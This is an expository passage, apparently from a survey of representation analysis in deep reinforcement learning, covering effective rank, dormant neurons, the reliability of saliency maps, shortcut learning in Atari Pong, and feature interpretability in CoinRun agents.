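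Gulcehre and colleagues trained agents with 256 combinations of settings on the games Asterix and Gravitar. Effective rank correlated strongly with return in ReLU networks but not in tanh networks. On Gravitar, ReLU agents with above-median rank scored 1.15 more on a normalized scale than those with lower rank, while the difference was 0.19 for tanh agents. Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the rank by about 67 on average but did not reliably improve performance.

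Rank also varied over a single training run. It fell sharply in the first few updates, sometimes to a single digit, without harming the agent, then rose as the agent learned to play well. In some long runs it collapsed again, and performance often collapsed too, with many neurons dead. Low rank can therefore occur both in an agent that has barely started learning and in one whose network has broken down. Across 12 learning rates, rank was low for the smallest because those agents were still in the early phase, and for the largest because those agents had reached the later collapse.

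Several other comparisons contradict the idea that higher rank means better features:

- Agents trained by behaviour cloning had much higher ranks than offline DQN agents but earned less. The DQN agents also kept more of their score when the researchers shifted or rescaled the screens.
- Adding CURL's self-supervised loss with a large weight prevented rank collapse but made the agents worse. Moderate weights changed neither rank nor performance much.
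- In another experiment, the researchers froze a partly trained agent so that it only generated play, and let a copy continue learning from that play. When the copy learned from observed returns, its rank rose while its performance fell.

The agents in these comparisons differ in more than their rank, so the results do not show that a high rank is harmful. Gulcehre and colleagues speculate that a high rank can keep a network from ignoring irrelevant parts of the screen.

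They also found the same correlation as Kumar and colleagues in ReLU networks after long value-based training, so the two sets of results don't conflict. They report that performance was poor only when the rank was extremely low. Within one algorithm and architecture, a sudden fall to a rank near 1 is a useful warning sign, but the difference between ranks of 150 and 200 is little help in judging which agent is better.

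### Dormant neurons

A neuron can be almost inactive without being completely dead. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, score each neuron by comparing its average output with that of its layer. For neuron $i$ in a layer of $H$ neurons, the score is

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\,|h_k(x)|}$$

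where $h_i(x)$ is the neuron's output for input $x$. A neuron is dormant if its score is no higher than a threshold $\tau$. In a layer of four neurons with average outputs of 2.0, 1.2, 0.76 and 0.04, the scores are the same numbers, because the layer's average is 1. With $\tau = 0.1$, a quarter of the layer is dormant, and with $\tau = 0.025$ none of it is. Sokar and colleagues use both thresholds, as well as a threshold of zero.

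The share of dormant neurons in DQN rose steadily during training, and it rose faster with more updates per step of experience. In an image classifier trained on fixed labels, dormancy fell, but when the labels were shuffled every 20 passes through the data, it jumped at each shuffle. An offline agent also developed dormant neurons even though its data never changed, but it did not when trained on fixed random targets. Moving targets therefore seem to be the main cause, which fits Kumar and colleagues' emphasis on bootstrapping.

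Removing dormant neurons during training did not change the agents' returns. A neuron that always outputs zero contributes nothing to the current policy, so removing it can only matter if it would have become active again later. A network can therefore have a high share of dormant neurons and still produce a good policy. The concern is that it has fewer active neurons left for learning something new.

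To test whether dormant neurons hinder learning, Sokar and colleagues trained a network with many of them to reproduce the outputs of a good DQN agent. Its performance got worse over time, whereas a freshly initialized network kept improving. The first network had already been trained, though, so other effects of that training may also have contributed to the difference.

ReDo, a remedy for dormant neurons, periodically gives them new random input weights and sets their output weights to zero. If the neurons were completely inactive, this does not change the network's outputs, so any benefit has to come from later learning. On 17 Atari games, DQN's performance collapsed when the number of updates per step increased from the default of 0.25 to as much as 2. With ReDo, the agents benefited from the extra updates. The choice of neurons mattered, since resetting random neurons or the most active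 ones caused performance to collapse.

ReDo had this effect while raising the effective rank only slightly. On Demon Attack, the average was 449 without ReDo and 471 with it, an increase of about 5 percent. Both are close to the maximum of 512, so at least in this game the benefit is unlikely to come from repairing a collapsed representation. On simulated robots, ReDo maintained performance but did not improve it, and the researchers suggest that those networks had more capacity than they needed.

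A useful neuron can also have a low average output. Suppose a neuron in a Seaquest agent outputs 1 on the one screen in a hundred that shows a diver, and 0 on the rest. If the layer's average output is 0.5, the neuron's score is 0.02, and ReDo with a threshold of 0.025 would reset it. Conversely, a neuron that outputs 5 on every screen counts as active, although its output doesn't help distinguish one screen from another.

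Liu, Wu and colleagues object in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) that neuron activity is the wrong thing to measure in newer architectures. Many of these architectures add the outputs of several branches together, so you can't tell from the final activation what each branch contributed. Normalization layers rescale outputs across a whole layer, and with activation functions other than ReLU, a neuron whose output is near zero can still be learning.

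GraMa, an alternative to the dormancy score, keeps the score's form but replaces each neuron's output with the size of the loss's gradient with respect to that output. This measures how strongly the current training data push the neuron to change. In a task where a simulated dog had to walk, ReDo reset many neurons with large gradients and missed many with small ones. That comparison takes gradients as the standard, so performance is a fairer test. On three image-based dog tasks with a modern network, resets guided by activity failed to restore learning. On simple networks, resets guided by gradients worked about as well as ReDo. GraMa may therefore be better at identifying which neurons can still learn, but it doesn't measure whether the features they compute now are good.

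### Collapse in policy-gradient training

The agents in the rank studies so far mostly learned value functions by bootstrapping. Moalla and colleagues looked for the same problem in PPO, which trains a policy network alongside a value network. They used six Atari games and four simulated robots, testing each robot with two activation functions and running five seeds per configuration. The policy network's rank declined in five of the six games and in seven of the eight robot setups.

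PPO collects a batch of experience and trains on it several times before collecting more. More passes made the rank fall faster. The policy's performance eventually collapsed in three of the six games and for three of the four robots.

In the collapsed policies, nearly all the neurons in the last hidden layer were dead, so every screen produced the same features. The output then depended only on constants in the final layer, and the agent chose among its actions almost uniformly. This makes the link between rank and return clear in this case. A probe can also detect this kind of collapse, as it did for the frozen Atari encoders trained with BYOL alone.

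PPO has a safeguard against sudden policy changes. Once an update has raised or lowered the probability of a recorded action by more than a set fraction, that sample stops contributing to further change in the same direction. Moalla and colleagues argue that this safeguard becomes unreliable as the rank collapses. If two screens have almost the same features, an update based on one also changes the action probabilities for the other, even if the second screen's sample no longer contributes.

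In the game Phoenix, the value network's rank was still high when the policy collapsed, so measuring only that network would have missed the problem. In most environments, the value network's rank deteriorated only after the policy had got worse and rewards had become rarer. Poor play therefore lowered the rank, at least in the value network, which reverses the usual explanation that low rank causes poor play. A plot in which rank and return fall together is compatible with either explanation, so researchers need to check which fell first.

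### Raising rank and return together

An experiment that changes the features is better evidence than a correlation. *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (Saheb Pasand, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) added a loss that pushes the features toward an isotropic Gaussian distribution, which has equal variance in every direction. The loss projects the features onto random directions and compares each set of projections with a bell curve.

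Their argument starts from a linear output layer that has to follow moving targets. If $e$ is the gap between the layer's weights and the best weights for the current targets, it changes over time as

$$\dot e = -2\Sigma e - \Sigma^{-1}\dot b$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the features, and $\dot b$ describes how the targets are moving. The first term shrinks the error, but slowly in directions where the features vary little. The second term is the effect of the moving targets, which is largest in those directions.

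Suppose two features have a total variance of 2 and the targets stay still for one unit of time. With variances of 1 and 1, 14 percent of the error remains in each direction. With variances of 1.9 and 0.1, only 2 percent remains in the first direction but 82 percent in the second. An equal split is safest if you don't know which direction the next target will require, but the unequal split is better if the task only needs the first direction. Saheb Pasand and colleagues acknowledge that their loss may be suboptimal for tasks that need highly structured features.

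In PQN, a version of deep Q-learning that runs many copies of the environment in parallel, the loss raised the rank and reduced dormancy. Performance over training as a whole improved on 51 of 57 Atari games, with a median improvement of 138 percent and a mean of 889 percent. The mean is much larger because some games improved enormously. PPO also improved on most games, but by less.

These results show that the new loss helps, but not that it helps by raising the rank, since it also limits extreme feature values and keeps more neurons active. On a ten-game subset, the researchers tried a simpler loss that only encourages features to be uncorrelated and have similar variance. This should also raise the rank, but it produced smaller gains than the full Gaussian loss. If only rank mattered, the shape of the feature distribution should have made little difference.

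### A comparison of 260 vision models

Studies of agents usually cover a few algorithms and small networks. Arputharaj and colleagues compared label-free statistics on a much larger set of 260 networks, but these were pretrained vision models. They froze each network, computed the statistics from its features, and compared them with a linear probe's accuracy at labelling images. No policy affected the data, and the labels stayed fixed, so the study did not test the moving targets that seem to cause collapse in agents.

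Besides RankMe, the researchers tested intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many coordinates it takes to describe the surface that the features lie on. A wire bent through three-dimensional space varies in three directions, so its rank is 3, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because one number is enough to locate any point on it. The estimate uses the ratio $\mu_i$ of each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour to its distance to its nearest. For $N$ points, the most likely dimension is

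$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \mu_i}$$

In a space with many dimensions, a point's two nearest neighbours tend to be almost equally far from it. The ratios of these distances are then close to 1, so their logarithms are small and the estimated dimension is high.

The table gives rank correlations with accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. An asterisk marks correlations that were not statistically significant. ConvNeXt, RegNet, ResNet and ViT (vision transformer) are network architectures.

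| Models | RankMe | RankMe per feature | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.24 | −0.14* | −0.60 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.82 | 0.27* | −0.81 |
| RegNet | 0.90 | −0.54 | −0.56 |
| ResNet | 0.84 | −0.42* | −0.06* |
| ViT | 0.60 | 0.11* | −0.56 |
| Self-supervised | 0.23* | 0.61 | −0.69 |
| Supervised | 0.30 | −0.36 | −0.56 |

RankMe predicts accuracy poorly across all the models but appears to predict it very well within each architecture. Much of the correlation within architectures may be due to size, because a network with more features can reach a higher RankMe and larger networks are often more accurate. Dividing RankMe by the number of features left none of the four architectures with a significant positive correlation, and RegNet had a clearly negative one.

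Intrinsic dimension was the most consistent statistic, with lower values going with higher accuracy. This relationship did not hold for ResNets on CIFAR-100, and across all the models the correlation was only −0.18 on a dataset of scenes and −0.21 on satellite images. The training objective also mattered. A measure of how tightly the features cluster correlated with accuracy at −0.63 to −0.91 for self-supervised models on five of the six datasets, but did not correlate significantly for supervised models on any of the six.

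Arputharaj and colleagues suspect that RankMe does poorly because it does not separate useful variation from noise. They did not test this directly, but a small calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the robot that has to reach a door needs three features, each with a singular value of 10, so both its effective rank and its RankMe are 3. Adding 97 features of pure noise, each with a singular value of 1, raises the effective rank to 99 and RankMe to about 74. The added features contain no information about where the door is, and a new policy would have to learn to ignore them.

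## Heat maps tested by changing Breakout and Pong

Effective rank and dormancy describe a network's features as a whole, so neither shows which parts of the screen a policy responds to. For this, researchers often use saliency maps, which are heat maps laid over the input image that are brightest where the image most affects the network's output. If the robot that has to reach a door were steering by the lamp, the map should be bright over the lamp. Probes don't show whether the policy uses a given piece of information, but a saliency map seems to. To find out how far to trust these maps, researchers have changed Atari games and compared the results with expectations based on the maps.

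### Three ways to make a saliency map

The simplest maps use gradients. The researcher computes how much making each pixel very slightly brighter would change the network's outputs, and colours the pixel accordingly. Reinforcement learning researchers often call these Jacobian maps, after the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every pixel. But a gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose a neuron's output equals the ball's brightness up to 0.5 and stays at 0.5 for anything brighter. If the ball's brightness is 1, the gradient is zero, even though erasing the ball would lower the output by 0.5.

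Perturbation maps use larger changes. Greydanus and colleagues introduced them for Atari agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017). The idea is to blur one small patch of the screen at a time and see how the network reacts:

1. Run the network on the original image $x$ and record its logits $z(x)$, the raw scores that it converts into action probabilities.
2. Choose a point on the screen and make a mask $M$ that equals 1 at that point and fades to 0 around it.
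3. Mix in a blurred copy $B(x)$ of the image wherever the mask is high, multiplying pixel by pixel:

$$x' = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot B(x)$$

4. Run the network on the altered image and compute the saliency of the point:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert z(x) - z(x')\rVert^2$$

5. Repeat this for a grid of points and colour the image by the results.

This takes 289 altered images for an 84-by-84-pixel image with a point at every fifth pixel in each direction. If the agent also has a value function, the researcher can make a second map from changes in the value estimate.

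Suppose the logits for up, down and stay are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, and blurring the ball changes them to 1.2, 1.6 and 0.5. The saliency is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8^2 + 0.6^2) = 0.5$, and down becomes the most likely action. If blurring another patch raises all three logits by 1, the saliency there is 1.5, three times as high, but the action probabilities don't change because they depend only on the differences between logits. A bright patch may therefore have no effect on what the agent does. If it does have an effect, its brightness doesn't show which action it makes more likely.

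Object maps apply the same idea to whole objects. Software finds each object by matching the screen against a stored picture of it, then paints over the object in the background colour. The object's saliency is the resulting change in the network's value estimates. Researchers can also make maps for features in hidden layers, as they did for an agent that plays the game CoinRun.

### Forty-six claims, three of them tested

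People who look at a saliency map usually want to know more than which pixels matter. To examine how researchers had used the maps to explain Atari agents, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims, in 11 papers, that relied on saliency maps as evidence. In all 46, researchers interpreted the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on. In 40, they also explained the agent's behaviour, usually by working backwards to a representation that could have produced both the map and the behaviour. Only three claims had any further experimental support.

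Some of the claims are hard to test. One paper proposed that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could show that an agent had not "misunderstood" something. Another paper described an agent in the racing game Enduro as celebrating early, because the heat map's bright area moved from the cars to the counter when the goal was nearly complete.

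Heat maps can still be a good source of ideas. For example, visualizations of a Ms Pacman agent suggested that it might be memorizing positions. To test this, the researchers added a pellet right beside a path the agent had followed in training. The agent did not eat the pellet and repeated its practised moves, as expected if it had memorized the route.

Atrey and colleagues recommend stating every claim in a fixed form: a set of objects $X$ is salient, so the agent has learned a representation $R$, which results in behaviour $B$. They then change the game while preserving the meaning of $R$ and check whether the saliency still fits the claim.

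They also distinguish three kinds of change. A distortion alters the pixels but not the game's state, as blurring does, and can produce images the game would never show. A semantics-preserving change alters the game's state but keeps the concept of interest, as mirroring the whole board does. A "fat-hand" change accidentally alters the concept as well. Saliency maps rely mostly on distortions, so a test that alters the game's state can provide evidence missing from the maps.

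### A tunnel in another place

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A skilled player digs a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball gets behind it and destroys many bricks from above. DeepMind's researchers had made this tactic one of the best-known examples of play that looks intelligent. The tunnel lit up in Atrey and colleagues' heat maps, which could suggest that their agent had learned to aim at tunnels.

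In the recommended form, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which leads it to hit the ball toward the tunnel. If so, a tunnel should be about equally salient wherever it appears. Atrey and colleagues tested this with Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers set the game's state directly. They trained their agent with A2C (advantage actor-critic), another policy-gradient method.

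When they shifted the bricks left, the tunnel became less salient, and when they shifted them right, it became more salient. The paddle happened to be on the right, so they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the pattern still did not follow the tunnel. Mirroring the bricks, with or without the ball and paddle, did not produce a mirrored map either. The apparent response to tunnels depended heavily on location.

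This result is strong evidence against inferring the agent's aim from the map, but weaker evidence about the aim itself. Atrey and colleagues measured how bright the tunnel was on the map, not how often the agent hit the ball into a tunnel they had moved. The agent may also have learned to use tunnels only where it usually dug them. That would explain the lopsided maps, but the agent would still not have learned the general concept that the claim attributes to it.

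### The score display in Amidar

The other two case studies used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player must cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that repeats the same moves sees the same score at the same point on its route. It could be using the score to look up its next move.

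Atrey and colleagues tested this by changing the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number at similar intervals, held it fixed, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected in the first 1,000 steps, typically because it died early. But the score's saliency changed over time in nearly the same way as in the original game.

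They also measured the correlation between changes in reward and changes in saliency. It ranged from −0.10 to 0.29 across the three kinds of map, so changes in saliency accounted for at most about 8 percent of the variation in reward changes.

The heat maps highlighted the score, and changing the score did affect the agent. But the maps did not show how much harm each change would do.

The last hypothesis was that enemies become more salient as they get closer, which would suggest that the agent identifies nearby enemies to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues thought they saw this pattern in the maps. In object maps from 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and saliency was significantly positive for one enemy, significantly negative for another, and not significant for the other three.

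The paper reports no correlation, but its figures for the perturbation maps show a weak one in the expected direction for all five enemies, between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13, and only one was significant. Someone watching the perturbation maps might therefore have seen a real pattern, but distance had little or no effect on saliency.

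Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are a tool for exploring an agent's behavior, not for explaining it. Their experiments show that a researcher can't tell a correct explanation from a wrong one by looking at the map. The experiments cover two games and one training algorithm, so they don't show how often maps mislead.

### The wrong paddle in Pong

In Pong, the agent and a built-in opponent each move a paddle up and down to return a ball. The first to 21 points wins, so the final score difference ranges from −21 to 21. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) made saliency maps for agents trained with PPO and with DQN. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that watches the ball and tries to get it past the opponent.

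The researchers found the problem by building an agent whose decisions a person can read. It has three stages:

1. The first stage lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as position and size. In the experiments, software read these from the console's memory.
2. The second stage computes relations between the objects, such as distances and speeds, using functions that the researchers chose in advance.
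3. The third stage chooses an action. A small neural network learns to do this with PPO, and the researchers then train a decision tree to imitate the network.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, so anyone can follow the path from a particular screen to an action. In the game Skiing, for example, the tree turned the skier right because the left flag was more than 15 pixels away horizontally. In Pong, the agent with the tree averaged 17.2 points, slightly more than the 16.4 of a PPO agent that learned from pixels. But its moves were based on a comparison of the two paddles' heights and were largely unrelated to the ball.

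This works because the opponent's paddle follows the ball's height with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the positions every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996 between the height of the ball and that of the opponent's paddle. An agent that keeps level with the opponent is therefore nearly level with the ball, and its own paddle is 16 pixels tall, which leaves some room for error. The ball also flickers on the screen, which the researchers suggest makes the opponent's paddle a more reliable cue.

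The opponent's paddle is a shortcut like the lamp above the door, and the researchers tested it similarly, by breaking the link between the two cues. In the first modified version of the game, they made the opponent invisible but kept it playing. Agents trained on the original game dropped to the level of random play, whether they had learned from pixels or from the list of objects. DQN agents dropped similarly.

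In the second version, the opponent stops moving once it has returned the ball and starts again after the agent hits the ball back. Suppose the opponent hits the ball at a height of 100 and the ball reaches the agent's side at 140. The opponent's paddle would have followed the ball to about 140 in the original game, but here it stays at 100, so an agent that keeps its paddle level with the opponent's misses the ball by a wide margin.

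Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) built this version in *HackAtari* by tracking the ball's direction and overwriting the memory cell that controls the opponent's paddle whenever the ball was moving toward the agent. PPO agents trained on the original game scored 16.0 on it and −12.6 against the still opponent, which is like winning 21 to 5 and then losing 21 to 8. Random play scored −20.1, so the agents kept about a fifth of their advantage over random play.

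The Pong maps correctly showed that the ball and both paddles affected the network's output. They did not show that the agent used the opponent's paddle to decide where to put its own, but observers could assume it did if they would use that strategy themselves. From maps of another Pong agent, Greydanus and colleagues reported that it attended to little besides its own paddle, not even the ball. They inferred that it had learned a precise series of moves that beat this particular opponent, which was one of the 43 claims without further experimental support.

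The researchers repaired the readable agent simply by removing the opponent from its list of objects, so that the policy could not use it. The new agent scored 17.5 on the original game, about the same as before, and could also play the version with the invisible opponent. It won by returning steep shots that the opponent finds hard to catch. The researchers also observed that agents given an extra reward for staying level with the ball did not rely on the opponent's paddle.

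An agent that learns from pixels has no such list, so a researcher would have to paint over the paddle in its input or change the game it trains on. Changing the game seems to work here, since PPO agents trained against the still opponent scored 18.1 against it.

### Agents and people on easier games

HackAtari provides 50 such variations of 16 Atari games. PPO agents were trained on the original games with three random seeds, then tested on changed versions without further training. Other agents trained directly on the changed versions. At least three people practised each original game and then played both versions. The table gives average scores.

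| Game and change | PPO: original game | PPO: changed game | PPO trained on changed game | People: original game | People: changed game | Random play: changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 | −10.8 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 | 0 |
| Freeway, cars at equal speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 | 0 |
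| Freeway, cars in one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 | 0 |
| Frostbite, ice stays still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 | 59 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 | 0 |
| Ms Pacman, another maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 | 135 |
| Pong, still opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 | −20.1 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 | 109 |

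The PPO agents did worse on all nine changed versions. People did better on all but one-armed Boxing, which is harder than the original. The agents' scores fell by anywhere from 15 percent in Frostbite to 100 percent in Donkey Kong and Kangaroo.

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended the comparison to 17 games and 32 variations, with several training algorithms, several network architectures and far more human players. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the experiment and 128 remained after exclusions, although the main text gives the number as 134. The agents' scores fell sharply on simpler versions of the games they had trained on, while people generally coped. On the study's web page, Delfosse and Blüml mention agents that fail to cross a road even when the cars are not moving.

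The researchers attribute these failures to shortcuts. *JAXtari* (2026), which presents a faster, easy-to-modify version of the Atari benchmark, cites the 2025 study as evidence that high scores often come from shortcut learning.

### Unfamiliar screens or a wrong cue

A score may also drop because a network can fail on images unlike those it trained on, even if it used the right cue in training. The probe that predicted a mug's position failed in a similar way when the room became brighter. In Freeway, changing only the colour of the cars lowered the PPO agents' score by 22 percent. A lower score after a change is therefore not enough to show that an agent was following the wrong object.

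The usual reply is that the changes make the games easier and that people have no trouble with them. This is a good reason to see the drops in performance as a real weakness in the agents, but it gives less support for blaming a shortcut. People would probably cope whether or not the agents relied on a shortcut, because they already know from everyday life that a car painted black is still a car. Their success doesn't explain why an agent without that knowledge fails.

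The human Pong scores in the 2024 comparison are also weaker evidence than they are made out to be. People lost heavily in both versions, averaging −13.7 and −12.2, and this small improvement is well within the spread of the scores. The PPO agent's drop of almost 29 points is striking because the same change hardly affected people, but the agent was still about as good as they were afterward.

Some of the largest drops probably have little to do with misleading cues. Agents scored 0 in Donkey Kong without barrels and in Kangaroo without dangers, but so did agents trained on those versions from the start. In the original Kangaroo, agents tend to collect points by punching monkeys on the bottom floor and never learn to climb to the top. Without the monkeys, climbing is the only way left to score. This is a failure of exploration, or of the reward, and it would occur even if the agent's features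 were excellent.

In the other games, agents trained on the changed versions help test whether those versions are too hard. In Ms Pacman, these agents scored 2,228 in the new maze, nearly as much as the original agents did in the old one. The new maze is therefore not too hard for PPO, and the original agents' score of 456 there must come from what they learned in training. The researchers conclude that the original agents follow a remembered pattern and have not learned to navigate. But the comparison doesn't show whether the original agents failed because they relied on a wrong cue or because the screen was unfamiliar, since agents trained in the new maze are also familiar with how it looks.

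For Pong, the test with a still opponent gives better evidence than the test with an invisible one. Hiding the opponent's paddle changes the pixels but not how the opponent plays, so it is close to what Atrey and colleagues call a distortion. A screen without an opponent never occurs in ordinary play, so hiding the paddle could disrupt a network that normally tracks the ball just because some of its features take on values they never had in training. It is also debatable whether hiding the paddle makes the game easier, because the player can no longer see where the opponent is.

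The repaired agent's success shows that a player can win without seeing the opponent. It doesn't settle this question, though, because the opponent was never among that agent's inputs, so its inputs hadn't changed.

When the opponent stays still, every object looks the same as before and is in a place where it could normally be. Only the combination of the ball's height and the opponent's paddle height is new. The two explanations also predict different mistakes. An agent that follows the opponent should put its paddle level with the opponent's, while an agent that is merely confused has no reason to. A researcher could test this by recording the height of the agent's paddle each time the ball arrives and checking whether it is closer to the height of the ball or of the opponent's paddle.

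Another useful test would be to make an equally unfamiliar change that should not affect play, such as hiding the score display. If agents still won easily without the score but lost badly without the opponent, unfamiliarity alone would be a poor explanation for the losses.

The evidence for a shortcut is strongest for the agent with a readable decision tree. The tree compares the paddles' heights, that comparison stops working in the changed games, and an agent without access to the opponent's paddle does not have the problem. The evidence is less direct for the agents that learn from pixels, because they have no tree to read. Their drops in performance fit the same explanation, and the correlation of 0.996 means that training gave them almost no reason to rely on the ball instead of the opponent's paddle.

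It is also unclear whether the pixel agents fail because of the encoder or the policy. The readable agent's inputs included the ball's exact position, so only its policy was at fault. A pixel agent might have the same problem, or its encoder might represent the ball too poorly for any policy to catch it. As with the robot and the lamp, retraining only the policy, here against the still opponent, would fix the first problem but not the second.

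## Readable features and a misplaced goal in CoinRun

The decision tree in Pong was readable because its inputs were a list of objects. An agent that learns from pixels has no such list, but its hidden layers may contain something like one. Researchers looked for this in CoinRun, a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without touching obstacles such as buzzsaws and moving enemies. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game and made the coin the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on some and test it on others, which is close to having a held-out test set.

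### Features for coins, enemies and buzzsaws

In 2020, researchers at OpenAI trained a CoinRun agent with PPO for about two billion steps and tried to work out what its features meant. The network took one 64-by-64-pixel image and produced action probabilities and a value estimate. Because only the coin brings reward, the value estimate is roughly the chance of completing the level, discounted for time. The trained agent failed about one level in 200.

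The team concentrated on the third of the network's five convolutional layers. It has 32 channels, each a grid of numbers that shows how strongly a learned pattern is present in each part of the screen. To find out which of these numbers mattered, the team used attribution, which divides the value estimate among them. If $A(x)$ is the layer's output for screen $x$ and $F$ is the rest of the network up to the value estimate, the attribution is

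$$\left(\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\,d\alpha\right)\odot A(x)$$

The calculation raises the layer's output from zero to its actual level, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the output. The results add up to the value estimate minus the estimate the network would give if the layer's output were zero. This avoids the weakness of plain gradients described for saliency maps. For the neuron in that example, whose output stopped rising at a brightness of 0.5, the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half. The attribution is therefore 0.5, which is how much the output would fall if the ball disappeared.

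One screen yields far too many attributions to read one by one, so the team condensed them with non-negative matrix factorization. They sampled a few thousand screens and built a matrix $M$ with a row for each position on each screen and a column for each channel. They then looked for two smaller matrices without negative entries such that

$$M \approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a combination of channels, and $W$ gives the amount of each combination at each position. Attributions can be negative, so the team put the positive and negative parts in separate rows. The combinations can't cancel each other, which makes them easier to interpret. Most were close to single channels.

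The researchers named each feature by looking at the screen patches that activated it most strongly. They found features for coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left, among others. Coins usually raised the value estimate and enemies usually lowered it. The features also helped explain some of the network's errors. At one point the value estimate jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single step because the network treated a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall as a coin.

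### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

The team tested two of the names by editing the network's weights. If $v$ is the direction in the layer's 32 channels that corresponds to buzzsaws, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

removes whatever part of the layer's output lies along $v$ and leaves the rest alone. The researchers built $P$ into the next layer's weights, so that nothing after it could receive the buzzsaw feature. They did the same for left-moving enemies in a second copy of the network, and ran each version on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that each agent failed, by cause.

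| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made buzzsaw failures 34 times as common and hardly affected other kinds of failure. The second edit also raised failures from right-moving enemies, perhaps because enemies can change direction. These results are much better evidence that the policy uses the features than a heat map or a probe would be, because the researchers changed one feature at a time and watched what the agent did.

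The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws, causing about 39 percent of the extra failures that invisible buzzsaws caused. Repeating the procedure raised this to around 50 percent, but the team could not raise it further without harming the agent's other abilities. The network must therefore have other ways of detecting buzzsaws. The team did not try the same edit on the coin feature.

### More levels and more readable features

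Feature visualization, another common method, failed almost completely. It starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels by gradient ascent to increase a chosen neuron's output. The resulting images often show what a neuron responds to in networks trained on photographs, but in the CoinRun network every layer after the first gave only featureless clouds of colour. The team tried changing the size of the random shifts applied to the image between steps, penalizing extreme colours, and retraining the agent on a version of the game with randomly generated graphics, but nothing made a noticeable difference.

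They think this is because CoinRun requires little visual skill. A network can recognize a coin from a small arrangement of pixels, and this works as long as it only sees game screens. But gradient ascent searches all possible images, and outside the game a network that uses such a shortcut can respond to almost anything.

The team's success with the other methods seemed to depend on how many levels the agent had trained on. They trained 14 agents, two at each of seven level counts, and two researchers separately rated how interpretable eight features of each agent were. Every agent completed more than 99 percent of its training levels. The table gives averages for the other measurements, with the lowest and highest individual ratings in brackets.

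| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% (4–53) |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% (6–23) |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% (10–21) |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% (24–45) |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% (54–90) |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% (75–90) |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% (70–96) |

An agent trained on 100 levels appeared to have memorized how many steps remained in each one, using irrelevant background objects to keep track. Its training score did not reveal this and was slightly higher than that of agents trained on more levels.

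From these results the team proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network will usually develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as whole objects, if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but has only a handful of graphics and rules, and the team found interpretable features for objects but not for finer or more abstract patterns. The rationale for "only if" is that when the data hardly vary, a network can do well with features that fit only those data, and such features are unlikely to match a human concept. The "if" part holds less strictly, because a feature must also be useful for the task.

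The researchers call the hypothesis highly unproven and the experiment mainly illustrative. The raters did not know how many levels each agent had trained on, but they could sometimes guess from how smooth its value curve was. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which could have biased the result. For one agent trained on 100 levels, the two raters gave scores of 53 and 9 percent. The random graphics also failed to help feature visualization, which counts somewhat against the hypothesis, at least in its simple form.

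### A coin in another place

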